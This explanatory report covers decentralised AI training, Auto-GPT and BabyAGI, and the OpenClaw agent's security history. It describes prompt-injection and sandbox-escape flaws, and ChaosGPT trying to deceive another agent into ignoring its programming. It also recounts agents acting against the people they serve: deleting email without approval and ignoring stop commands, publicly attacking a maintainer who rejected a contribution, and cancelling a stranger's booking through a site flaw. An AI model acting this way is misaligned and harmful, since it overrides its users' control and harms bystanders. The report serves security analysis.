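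This is less alarming because Covenant-72B is only modestly capable. It performed about as well as Meta's largest Llama 2 model, from 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024. Still, a basic test of what it would refuse to do would have cost very little compared with the training.

Prime Intellect could have halted INTELLECT-2 at any time, because its own machines updated the weights, handed out the tasks and could block any participant. Jaghouar and colleagues regarded this central coordination as a weakness and planned to replace it with direct connections between participants. That would protect a run from a single failure but make it harder to stop. Nous Research says that automatic contracts coordinate Psyche's runs with "no human intermediary", but it could presumably have turned participants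 away while it was screening them.

Anyone could help train Covenant-72B, but Covenant AI chose the training text and the model's design, and adjusted the training settings partway through. All the participants exchanged their work through storage from one American company, Cloudflare, which could have interrupted the run by closing their accounts.

Whoever controlled the payments could have disrupted it too. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Steeves had cut off payments to the company's subnets and effectively controlled the three-person group that manages network upgrades. He called this "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports Steeves's reply that he had no power to suspend payments, and that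 he had sold some of his holdings in the subnets, which affected their payments as anyone's sale would. He did not answer the claim about upgrades. Even on his account, a wealthy holder can influence which projects get paid, a problem that SingularityNET's token votes share.

### Would limits on large training sites reach them?

The developers' main argument is that no single owner should control powerful AI. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* warns that if only large corporations can afford to train advanced models, those models will follow one company's idea of alignment. Prime Intellect objects to relying on companies that "want to win and own it all". Publishing the weights partly addresses this concern, since anyone with suitable hardware can then use the model without permission. People who lent their computers gained much less power, because a company still decided what the model would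 learn.

The same lack of a single owner worries people who want governments to be able to limit dangerous training. Inspectors would have no giant computing centre to find, as with the scattered machines that Goertzel plans for Hyperon. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, so a full round used about 160 of them in up to 20 places, none of which would stand out. Records of who buys or rents these expensive data-centre processors could still help investigators. INTELLECT-2's workers could use consumer graphics cards, which would be far harder to track.

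A legal limit on the total computing used to train a model would apply wherever the machines were. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. If a larger distributed run crossed the threshold, regulators would need to find somebody to hold responsible. This would be simple for the models in the table, because a known organisation published each of them, but much harder if developers succeeded in removing central coordination. The largest model in the table so far was trained on a single cluster, which an inspector could visit.

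## Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two open-source agents from spring 2023, sent requests to OpenAI's models and acted on the replies. Unlike the projects that pooled strangers' computers, they didn't train a model, so anyone with an ordinary computer and an OpenAI account could run one.

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the games and software company Significant Gravitas, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, according to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*. Two days earlier, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima had shared a similar agent on Twitter. He then published a shorter version, BabyAGI, with 105 lines of working code. He explained in the project's original README, its introductory file, that the name came from the reaction to the first version. In *The Future of Work*, Auto-GPT developers Richards, Naihin and van der Leer (2023) described agents that write code as a stepping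 stone to AGI.

### From a goal to an action

A language model on its own only produces text. Auto-GPT turned that text into actions and gave the results back to the model, in a loop that Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes. Suppose a user wants the opening hours of two museums saved in a file:

1. The user types the goal. Auto-GPT adds some rules and a list of available commands, such as searching the web or writing a file, and sends everything to the model.
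2. The model replies with a plan, its reasoning and one command, in this case a web search for the first museum.
3. Auto-GPT shows the command to the user and, if the user approves, runs the search.
4. The search returns a list of links.
5. Auto-GPT adds the command and its result to a running record, which acts as the agent's memory.
6. It sends the longer record back to the model, which chooses the next command, such as opening the museum's website.

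The loop was supposed to repeat until the file contained both sets of hours and the model chose the command that ends the task. In practice, Positive Security found that Auto-GPT easily got stuck on simple tasks, repeated itself endlessly or went off topic.

BabyAGI organised the same loop around a to-do list. One request to the model carried out the task at the top, a second created new tasks from the result, and a third reordered the list. The program stored results in a database that could retrieve them by similarity of meaning, as Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?*. For the museums, the first task might be to identify their websites, and the result would lead to a new task for each site. But the basic script could not look anything up. A demonstration in LangChain's *BabyAGI* produced a list of tasks but no concrete results because the agent had no tools, which also limited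 the harm it could do.

### More contributions than anyone could judge

Auto-GPT became popular almost at once. By 14 April it had 110 contributors and 49,200 stars, according to an archived page cited by Brevis Research. GitHub users star a project to bookmark or endorse it. Auto-GPT had more than 300 contributors by the end of June, and Richards and colleagues put the number above 460 that autumn.

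At one stage a new pull request arrived every two hours. Silen Naihin, one of the developers, recalled that they had no good way to judge or test the submissions. The developers responded by building a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that helped maintainers see whether changes made agents more capable, but not whether they made them safer. Success rates on it rose from about 35% to 55% during August 2023, although Naihin called the results noisy and messy.

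Anyone could propose a change, but only maintainers could merge one. AutoGPT's *Team structure* also describes "catalysts", trusted contributors who sorted incoming reports and pull requests before a maintainer made the final decision. This saved maintainers some time, but the people best qualified to review changes were also the most likely to be busy with their own parts of the project.

In June 2023, *Maintaining*, AutoGPT's guide for maintainers, allowed them to merge a change that improved the agent's performance but fell short of the project's highest standards, provided that the benefit clearly outweighed the work of tidying up later. It said this was not permission to merge mediocre work. Its checklist for a new release included testing and announcements on Discord, Twitter, Instagram and Reddit, but no separate security review. The developers also aimed to publish a release every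 Thursday.

In the third quarter of 2023, a new company took over much of the work. It hired most of the maintainers and received $12 million from the investment firm Redpoint Ventures. Richards and colleagues said they had chosen Redpoint partly because it was committed to keeping the project open source. Outsiders kept contributing, and by June 2024 the project had accepted changes from more than 700 people. But most of the people who could merge changes now worked for the company, and the AutoGPT team wrote that the company and the project could no longer "be seen separately".

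BabyAGI had no such organisation. Nakajima told contributors that he was new to open source, ran an investment firm by day and would generally check pull requests after his children were in bed, though not every night.

### Safety measures at release

The main safeguard in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* was user approval. For each proposed command, the user could approve it, approve a chosen number of commands in advance, or exit. The user could turn on "continuous mode" to run every command without approval. The documentation did not recommend this, and AutoGPT still warns that it is "potentially dangerous" and may cause the agent to run forever.

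The approval step offered some protection, but it depended on the user's patience and skill. The user had to read the agent's proposed code to spot a malicious program. Most people choose an agent to avoid this kind of work, and the option to approve several commands at once made it easy to stop reviewing them.

Users could also run Auto-GPT in Docker, which isolates programs in containers, but this was optional. One of the earliest user requests, number 27 in Ecosyste.ms's records, was titled "Isolate VMs and Networks" and had a security label.

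By June 2023, Auto-GPT had a few stricter defaults. Its file commands could reach only a designated folder, and users had to enable shell commands, which give direct control of the operating system, in the settings. Otherwise, the project relied on disclaimers. A copy of the Significant Gravitas README calls the software experimental and says users accept all the risks, including loss of data.

BabyAGI ran continuously by design. KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023) advised users to monitor it, partly because it could run up a large bill. The article also reported that Nakajima planned to add a "security/safety agent". The first release of the script did not include one.

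### How a web page could take over the agent

In June 2023, researchers at Positive Security spent a week examining Auto-GPT. They found that text on a web page could make the agent run an attacker's code, even if the user had only asked for a summary of the page. The attack, a prompt injection, worked more than 90% of the time after about a day of refinement.

The user still had to approve the code, unless they had approved commands in advance or turned on continuous mode. For its demonstration, Positive Security assumed a user who trusted the agent's harmless-looking three-step plan and approved the steps together. After reading the page, the model made a new plan, which the agent followed instead. The researchers also found that an attacker might be able to disguise text as a message from Auto-GPT itself, although they only managed to change the text's colour.

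Two further flaws could let the attacker's code escape its sandbox and access the rest of the computer the next time the user started Auto-GPT. One affected people who built the Docker version from files in the project's code instead of following the official instructions. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023) rates it 8.1 out of 10 for severity. The other affected some versions that ran without Docker, and OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023) rates it 7.5.

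| Flaw | Reported | Fix merged | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text could lead to code running | 14 June | No reliable fix | – |
| Escape from the Docker container | 14 June | 26 June | 12 days |
| Text disguised as system messages | 14 June | 27 June | 13 days |
| Escape from the sandbox without Docker | 20 June | 21 June | 1 day |
| Bypass of the list of banned shell commands | 20 June | No easy fix | – |

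The developers acknowledged the first report the day they received it. Two weeks later, on 28 June, they released version 0.4.3 with the three fixes, and they published security advisories on 10 July. This was a respectable response from a project with no company behind it yet. But while they were working on the first report, they released a new command that introduced the flaw in the version without Docker. There is no evidence that the relaxed merging rule caused this, though a weekly release schedule and too few reviewers make such mistakes more likely.

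The most important flaw remained. A language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. One proposed defence separates the model that reads untrusted text from the model that chooses actions. Positive Security thought this could not work for Auto-GPT, because its loop was designed to let the result of one action influence the next. OpenClaw, a later agent framework, had the same weakness.

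GPT-4 gave little protection against unsafe code. It sometimes rewrote one unsafe piece to make it harmless, but accepted another that did the same thing in a different way. Positive Security suspected that the model was repeating warnings from its training data about one well-known programming mistake rather than recognizing the danger in its own situation.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Agpt package* includes a 2024 advisory for another problem with the list of banned shell commands, a way around it in version 0.5.1. Positive Security had already advised users not to rely on the list, because people can write the same shell command in too many ways for a simple filter to catch them all.

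None of this shows that an attacker ever used the web-page flaw against a real user. The agent's unreliability may have helped prevent harm, because people had little reason to trust it with important work. When Naihin spoke about accidental harm that autumn, he used the example of another open-source agent, Open Interpreter. Reportedly, a user asked it to delete files of a certain type in one folder, and it deleted files of that type all over the laptop. Naihin still expected agents to need full control of a computer to do everything people can do. He said the team was working on safety research but did not present a solution.

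### ChaosGPT

A week after Auto-GPT's release, one user tested it with destructive goals. The user named the agent ChaosGPT, described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It ran in continuous mode, so nobody had to approve its actions. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and send requests to other agents.

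ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. It found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and planned to attract followers on Twitter. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that it also started a second agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the agent and told it to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself. By the time Vice published its article, ChaosGPT had produced only two tweets, on an account with 19 followers.

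The second agent's refusal is the only safeguard that visibly worked, and it blocked one request but did not end the run. Auto-GPT did not check whether a goal was acceptable, and its user had switched off the approval step. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the run by closing the user's account, since Auto-GPT relied on OpenAI's model for every decision, but neither article reports that it did.

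ChaosGPT achieved nothing because it had no workable plan and no way to get a weapon. Its model could find a fact about a bomb and write a menacing tweet, but could not use either to advance its goals. If the user had run a much more capable model in the same loop, with the same goals and settings, nothing in Auto-GPT would have restrained it. ChaosGPT's failure is therefore not evidence that Auto-GPT was safe. The episode does show how quickly somebody will give an open agent a destructive goal, even if only to make a YouTube video.

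### From autonomous agent to business software

In September 2024, the project, which now writes its name as AutoGPT, introduced a different product called the AutoGPT Platform. Users build workflows from blocks, each of which might call an AI model, run a script or connect to another service. AI Engineer's *AutoGPT* lists account research, draft marketing campaigns and recurring reports among its uses. AutoGPT's *Toran Bruce Richards* describes the Platform as a place where anyone can build and run agents that "work autonomously", a more modest purpose than the AGI the team spoke of in 2023.

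The change also affects how people supervise the software. The original agent asks before each command by default, whereas a Platform workflow can run on a schedule or in response to an event. A dashboard shows actions that need attention, but users exercise much of their control earlier, when they choose and connect the blocks. Fixed steps can make an agent more predictable because a web page has less influence over what happens next. People can still download the original, but AutoGPT's *Developer Platform* labels it "unsupported", so users should not expect further fixes.

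The Platform has had serious flaws of its own. NVD's *CVE-2026-24780 Detail* describes one from January 2026 in a block that could install new code on the server. The developers had disabled this block, but the server did not check whether it was disabled before running it, so any logged-in user could run any code. On a default installation that allowed sign-ups, an attacker could create an account to do this. Two weeks after that notice, OSV's *CVE-2026-26020* (2026) reported another route to the same disabled block and rated the flaw 9.4 (critical). The developers fixed each problem in a new version, but the first fix had evidently not covered every way of reaching the block.

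In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72922* (2026) described a way to bypass a secret check and start another user's workflow. vuln.today's *Autogpt* listed 12 other flaws that summer, eight of which could crash or overload a server, and reported no known public attack code for any of them. Most of these are ordinary web service faults that an attacker can exploit without fooling a language model.

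The developers now look harder for flaws, so a longer list does not necessarily mean that the software is getting worse. In March 2025 three of them attended a GitHub security programme. Two years after Positive Security's report, AutoGPT (2025) admitted that its policies had been "unprepared to handle the most serious responses from security researchers". The team revised those policies, set up automatic scans for known flaws and fixed weaknesses in its development tools that could have let intruders in.

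The backlog of pull requests also returned. In May 2026 AutoGPT had about 150 open, many written by AI agents, including OpenClaw. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the engineer Nicholas Tindle says contributors must complete a template with a test plan, and tests must cover at least 80% of the server code. Contributors must also sign a licence agreement in a web browser, which is difficult for agents, so a person usually has to get involved. If nobody signs within a week, the project closes the pull request.

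Tindle says that the project now almost never receives changes that don't work, a great improvement on 2023. But malicious code can also work and come with excellent tests, and a signature doesn't prove that the signer is honest, so maintainers still have to decide what to merge. Their most thorough automatic review uses eight agents and is so expensive that they run it only on very small or very large changes.

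BabyAGI remained a personal experiment. Nakajima archived the original in September 2024 and replaced it with a framework for agents that build themselves, which he maintains mostly alone on nights and weekends, according to SourcePulse's *babyagi by yoheinakajima*. In a notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*, he writes that he has never held a job as a developer, and that the code is "not meant for production use" and was published to share ideas and for experienced developers to play with.

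## OpenClaw: code, security work and incidents

OpenClaw is a personal AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025. He had spent 13 years building PSPDFKit, whose document software runs on more than a billion devices, according to Fortune (2026). The agent was previously called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Kasabji, in *The OpenClaw security crisis*, attributes two of the name changes to trademark pressure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

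Auto-GPT had been too unreliable for most people to trust with important work. OpenClaw worked well enough that many people soon connected it to their real email and files, so its flaws could do much more damage.

### What the agent can reach

OpenClaw can browse the web, shop, read and write files, send email, manage a calendar and take screenshots, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). Its central program, the gateway, passes the user's messages to a language model and carries out the commands the model returns, in a loop like Auto-GPT's. The gateway can also keep working while the user is away, for example by watching a mailbox for security notices and sending a message when one names a product the user runs.

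Sophos explains that security researchers use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. An email assistant has all three because it can read its owner's mail, receive a stranger's message containing hidden instructions, and send the owner's mail to that stranger.

A sandbox would limit the damage, but OpenClaw's users had to turn it on themselves. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter eric-burel quoted the line "sandboxing is opt-in" from the early documentation and urged everyone to switch it on immediately. Another commenter replied that people typically ran OpenClaw inside a separate sandbox and that he would not trust the built-in one anyway.

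OpenClaw does not include a language model, so users must connect one. The current setup program looks for existing ChatGPT, Codex or Claude sign-ins, and for models running on the same computer through Ollama and LM Studio, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. FAUN.dev's *OpenClaw* reports that a release from the first weeks of OpenClaw's popularity added support for Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash, open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Xiaomi. NVIDIA later offered a package that installs OpenClaw with its own open Nemotron models. No outside company can cut off a model that runs on the user's own machine, so OpenClaw's settings and the user's supervision matter even more in that case.

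### More changes than anyone could read

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that monthly commits, or saved changes, to OpenClaw's code rose from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, then fell to 7,124 in June. Pull requests peaked earlier, at 16,859 in March, or about one every two minutes and 40 seconds. Auto-GPT's maintainers had struggled with one every two hours. At ten minutes each, reading March's pull requests once would have taken about 18 people working full time that month.

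These figures do not show how many pull requests the maintainers merged, or how closely they read them. Steinberger wrote in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that most of the maintainers had day jobs. They relied on automatic tools to help sort reports and pull requests, scan code for known types of mistakes and test how the agent behaved after each proposed change. As with AutoGPT's tests, a harmful change could still pass all these checks.

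Steinberger published every release alone for the project's first months. He now shares the work with an employee of the OpenClaw Foundation, and each release goes through scripted checks and a sign-off. This is an improvement because one person's mistake or stolen password could previously have sent a harmful release to every user who updated.

Newcomers still write much of the code. Version 2.0, from August 2026, combined more than 16,000 pull requests. It had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, according to OpenClaw's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*. The maintainers therefore couldn't judge about three-fifths of the contributors by their earlier work on the project.

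### Steinberger, OpenAI and the foundation

In February 2026 Steinberger announced on steipete.me that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. He had spent the previous week talking to the major AI companies. He thought OpenClaw could become a huge company, but he did not want to run another one. He next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which he said would need much more thought about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would keep supporting OpenClaw as an open-source project, according to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026).

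The foundation is now a US nonprofit. It launched in mid-2026 with six engineers and four operations staff, as well as the volunteer maintainers. It raises money, pays people to work on the code and brings companies together to discuss standards for agents. It promises to keep the code under the permissive MIT licence.

The foundation has much less visible power over Steinberger. *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* says that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." The announcement does not mention any power to overrule him, delay an unsafe release or change the default settings against his wishes. The employee who helps with releases might notice a problem, but the foundation does not explain what would happen if that employee and Steinberger disagreed.

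OpenAI employs Steinberger, donates to the foundation and provides computing and security tools, but this does not mean that it controls the project. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, several of OpenAI's competitors also support OpenClaw, and the software works with their models. OpenAI has also promised to respect OpenClaw's independence, although the announcement does not say who could hold it to this promise. The strongest protection is the right to fork the project, but most users would probably not notice a fork and would keep installing Steinberger's updates.

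### The first serious flaws

OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, and researchers quickly found serious flaws. One of the first, CVE-2026-24763, let a logged-in user insert their own commands when OpenClaw ran a task in Docker. Another, CVE-2026-25253, could give an attacker control of the computer after the user clicked a malicious link. HackerNoobTips explains that OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from a link without checking it, and that the gateway did not check which website was connecting. The attacker could also switch off the sandbox through the same interface, so users who had turned it on as advised were still vulnerable.

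OpenClaw owners could be at risk even if they did not expose it to the public internet. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* showed how an ordinary web page could take over an agent running on the visitor's own computer. The gateway placed too much trust in connections from the same machine, which a web page open in the user's browser can also make. It allowed unlimited password guesses over these connections and approved new devices without asking the user.

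Other flaws were in how OpenClaw checked who was giving it commands. GitLab lists one in which OpenClaw could recognise approved Telegram users by their usernames instead of by permanent account numbers. People can change their usernames, and others can later claim the old ones. With one Slack setting, anyone who could message the agent privately could run commands meant only for approved users.

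### A flood of reports

Outsiders used AI to find many of these problems. The security company AISLE used its own system to find 15 of the 73 flaws that OpenClaw had disclosed at the time, including one rated 9.4 out of 10, and helped fix them. AISLE had an interest in advertising the result, but OpenClaw's users also benefited.

On 19 March a researcher using the name coygeek reported eight flaws, rated each at least 9 out of 10 and supplied a fix for every one, according to the blog post *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day*. Such ratings need some caution, because many reports labelled critical have been rejected. Steinberger wrote that the project had received 109 of them by the end of April, and that maintainers had published 14 and rejected the other 95 as invalid. Some reports described the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although it was designed to do so.

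OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April. Its maintainers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. Steinberger compared the reports to the flood that ended curl's bug bounty, but a much larger share of OpenClaw's were genuine, since about 41% led to an advisory.

OpenClaw's security policy describes what the software is supposed to do and whom it trusts, so a maintainer can reject a report about intended behaviour without a long argument. This saves time, but it also means a dangerous design choice does not count as a flaw if the policy permits it.

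Quick fixes could be incomplete. In the Hacker News thread *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*, Steinberger explained how one had failed. When a user tried to approve a new device, the corrected code checked whether the user had the right to grant the permissions the device requested. But a chat command called the same code without supplying the user's permissions, and the code approved the request instead of refusing it, so someone with limited access could use the command to get more. AutoGPT's developers made a similar mistake when they blocked one route to a dangerous feature and missed another.

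### How many installations were exposed

Several researchers tried to count the installations that anyone could reach over the internet. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of exposed control pages in a quick search. SecurityScorecard, a security rating company, later scanned the internet and found far more. OpenClaw News, a site written by an AI assistant that runs on OpenClaw, gave a still larger figure in its report on four critical flaws that the company Cyera discovered.

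| Count | Method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of control pages | O'Reilly's quick online search | Krebs on Security |
| 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses | SecurityScorecard's internet scan | HackerNoobTips |
| 245,000 servers | Not explained | OpenClaw News |

The rise from hundreds to 245,000 does not measure growth, because the counts used different methods and the method behind the last one is unknown. One address can also host several installations. SecurityScorecard's count is the most informative because the company also estimated that 63% of the deployments it saw were vulnerable and that 12,812 installations would let an attacker run code.

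The counts measure how many installations could be reached from the internet, not how many owners suffered a break-in. A reachable installation may have a strong password and hold nothing valuable. The counts also leave out private installations, which the web-page attack could reach.

### The Trail of Bits audit

By summer, OpenClaw was receiving more organised help. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the project as part of Patch the Planet, a programme the firm runs with OpenAI. AI models search a project's code for flaws, and engineers review the results before the project's maintainers see them. According to OpenAI, the engineers also help write and test the fixes. This addresses the main problem with bounties and unsolicited reports, which is that overworked maintainers have to weed out the false alarms themselves. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that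 the programme produced 64 pull requests and 51 issue reports across 19 projects in its first week.

The OpenClaw audit confirmed 24 flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account. The developers fixed all the flaws they considered actionable.

Many of the flaws had similar causes. The software sometimes lost track of permissions when one request led to several steps. It could also check one file or action and then use another, particularly when the same thing had more than one internal name. In other cases, an agent already running could keep its access after the owner had withdrawn it. An agent that works for hours has to check permissions again after it starts, whereas an ordinary program that finishes in a second may only need to check them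 at the start.

The auditors found no critical flaws, which is encouraging, especially after the winter's problems. But they did find 24 flaws in code that hundreds of earlier reports had already helped to correct. An audit also covers the code at only one point in time, and OpenClaw was changing by thousands of commits a month.

### Version 2.0 and the sandbox

OpenClaw released version 2.0 at the end of August, with fixes from the audit. Setup now stops an installation that would put OpenClaw on a network without a login. TechSpot lists other improvements, including a way to enter passwords without showing them to the model and approvals that expire if an automatic task changes. But the sandbox remained off by default. The new store for passwords and keys also did not encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026),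 an AI-generated summary of a report by the technology news site The Register.

Parvez Mohammed of TechLatest tested a later version in October, using a small open-weight Qwen model on his own Mac. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside the folder he had assigned to it, although it refused one request to create a file elsewhere, according to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026). OpenClaw's own security check had warned him that the sandbox was off while web access was on. A safer default would also protect users who don't run the check or don't understand its warning.

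Version 2.0 also lets several people share an agent, which is in tension with Steinberger's main security rule, "one trusted person per agent". Developers at the United Nations University (UNU) who were adapting OpenClaw for an organisation found that its default settings put everyone's conversations in one shared context, where one user could see another's files and keys. The new sharing controls let an owner decide who can read or join a session. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that these controls are not a security boundary, so colleagues who share an agent still need to trust one another.

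Steinberger used the same rule to answer *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He objected that they had disabled safeguards, granted broad access and left the sandbox off, then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. He was right to object to the disabled safeguards, but the sandbox is also off by default for ordinary users.

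### What users and developers reported

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied public reports about OpenClaw. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and had two language models pick out 1,218 that might concern security. People then read all of these and kept 162. The researchers also examined 358 security-tagged reports on GitHub and kept 180 that described a specific concern.

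The reports received 521 labels of 59 types from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The largest group, with 35% of the labels, concerned access, such as missing logins or agents with too many permissions. Another 18% concerned exposed information, and 17% untrusted input, including prompt injection. One user complained that the agent had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission. Another left it running overnight, and it repeated a failing task for six hours, using about two million tokens.

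Each of the 521 labels means only that a report contained evidence of a particular kind of weakness. Akhond and colleagues did not try to reproduce the problems. A report could receive several labels, and one Reddit post about exposed gateways and stored passwords received five. The same problem could also appear in several reports, and people are more likely to post when something fails than when nothing goes wrong. The study is therefore better evidence of what kinds of problems people encountered or feared than of how common each problem was.

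In the replies, Akhond and colleagues found 543 suggestions for using OpenClaw more safely. The most common were to give the agent fewer permissions (27%) and to isolate it from the rest of the computer (17%). Users were telling one another how to add protections that the software could have provided from the start.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent with the GitHub name crabby-rathbun opened a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The project had set the task aside for newcomers and required a person who understood the code to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of "prejudice" that was hurting matplotlib (Willison, 2026).

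Shambaugh wrote that the agent had researched his past work to portray him as a hypocrite and had speculated about his motives. The agent later published an apology. Its anonymous operator then contacted Shambaugh and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication, a claim that is hard to verify.

The model turned a routine rejection into a personal attack, when it could have accepted the decision or asked Shambaugh to reconsider. OpenClaw let it publish the attack without a person's approval. The operator had given the agent a GitHub account and a blog, then left it to look for work in scientific software with little supervision. OpenClaw also gives each agent a file describing its personality, and the operator used this file to instruct the agent not to back down and to push back when necessary. Those instructions do not excuse the model, but they made a hostile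 reply more likely.

The code was harmless, and Shambaugh did not give in. But open-source projects depend on maintainers being willing to reject contributions. If each rejection could bring a public attack that took seconds to write, some volunteers might approve a doubtful change to avoid trouble, or stop reviewing.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents post, many of them running on OpenClaw. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 as a project separate from OpenClaw. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. The website's public code contained a database key, and Schlicht had not set up the rules that should have limited what a visitor could do with it.

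The database held private messages, 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million login tokens for agents. With a token, an outsider could post as someone else's agent. Wiz informed Schlicht, who secured the database within hours. He had said earlier that AI had written all of the site's code for him.

The leak happened because an AI model wrote unsafe code for the website and Schlicht put it online without checking it adequately. Neither the agents on the forum nor OpenClaw's default settings caused it. The people who connected their agents had trusted a site that was only a few days old.

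OpenClaw's defaults could still have made the consequences worse. Wiz showed that an outsider could edit existing posts, so an attacker could have put hidden instructions in a popular post for thousands of agents to read, some of them with access to their owners' files and email. Wiz did not report that anyone had done this. A sandbox would have limited what those agents could do to their owners' computers, but it would not have protected an email account that an agent already had permission to use.

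### The Meta director's inbox

Later in February, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. It began deleting messages anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb," as quoted by Krebs on Security.

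Yue explained on X that the same instructions had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the conversation no longer fitted in the model's working memory. OpenClaw then replaced the earlier part with a summary, a process called compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

The model deleted email without clear permission and did not obey Yue's later messages. The missing instruction explains the deletion better than it explains the disobedience. The framework wrongly treated an important safety rule as ordinary conversation, which it might shorten or lose. A setting that blocked deletion until Yue pressed a button would have worked even if the model lost the instruction. Yue had also given an experimental agent permission to delete from her real inbox, which she called a rookie mistake. Read-only access would have been enough for the task she had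 set.

If a specialist in AI safety like her can misjudge what the agent will do, ordinary users cannot be expected to protect themselves by writing careful instructions.

This sort of behaviour has continued with more capable models. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that was trying to get its user into a gym class in Australia. The agent found that the booking website let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tested this flaw on the first person on the waiting list, and the cancellation went through. Agents from closed developers have gone much further to complete their tasks, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

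### Did public scrutiny come soon enough?

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because it was open, and there is good evidence for this. AISLE and coygeek could study the code without permission and send fixes with their reports. Oasis Security reported that the developers fixed the web-page flaw within 24 hours. Companies that depended on OpenClaw also contributed staff and security tools. Steinberger wrote that the number of new reports had fallen considerably by the end of April, although this could partly reflect declining interest.

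But the people who installed OpenClaw in January were using it before most of this work began. AISLE observed that millions of people were running it while very few were auditing it. Every flaw that coygeek reported in March was already on users' machines. Sophos advised people to run OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data, which would rule out most of what made it attractive.

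Closed development might not have prevented this, since a company could have released the same flaws and given outsiders less chance to find them. The better alternative was an open project with stricter settings, which users could relax once they understood the risks. In November 2025 Steinberger had some excuse, because he was sharing a hobby project and could not have known how popular it would become. By August 2026 he had paid staff, large corporate partners and months of evidence about what went wrong, but the sandbox was still off.

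He leaves such choices to users because tightening security had already meant removing features that people wanted, often to prevent attacks that someone using an agent alone would never face. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, described the same conflict to Fortune, saying that an agent becomes more "fun and interesting" but also more dangerous as people give it more access.

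Public scrutiny worked best on ordinary programming mistakes, because anyone could point to the faulty lines and propose corrections. It has had less effect on the sandbox, which the developers chose to keep off. It has also not solved prompt injection, which nobody can yet reliably fix.

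## ClawHub: checking the add-ons that users publish

OpenClaw's maintainers review changes to its code, but users also extend the agent with add-ons written by strangers. Most of these add-ons come from ClawHub, a public registry that opened alongside OpenClaw and mainly offers skills. Attackers published hundreds of malicious skills there in early 2026, and ClawHub has since relied mainly on automatic scanners to find such skills.

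### How a text file can do harm

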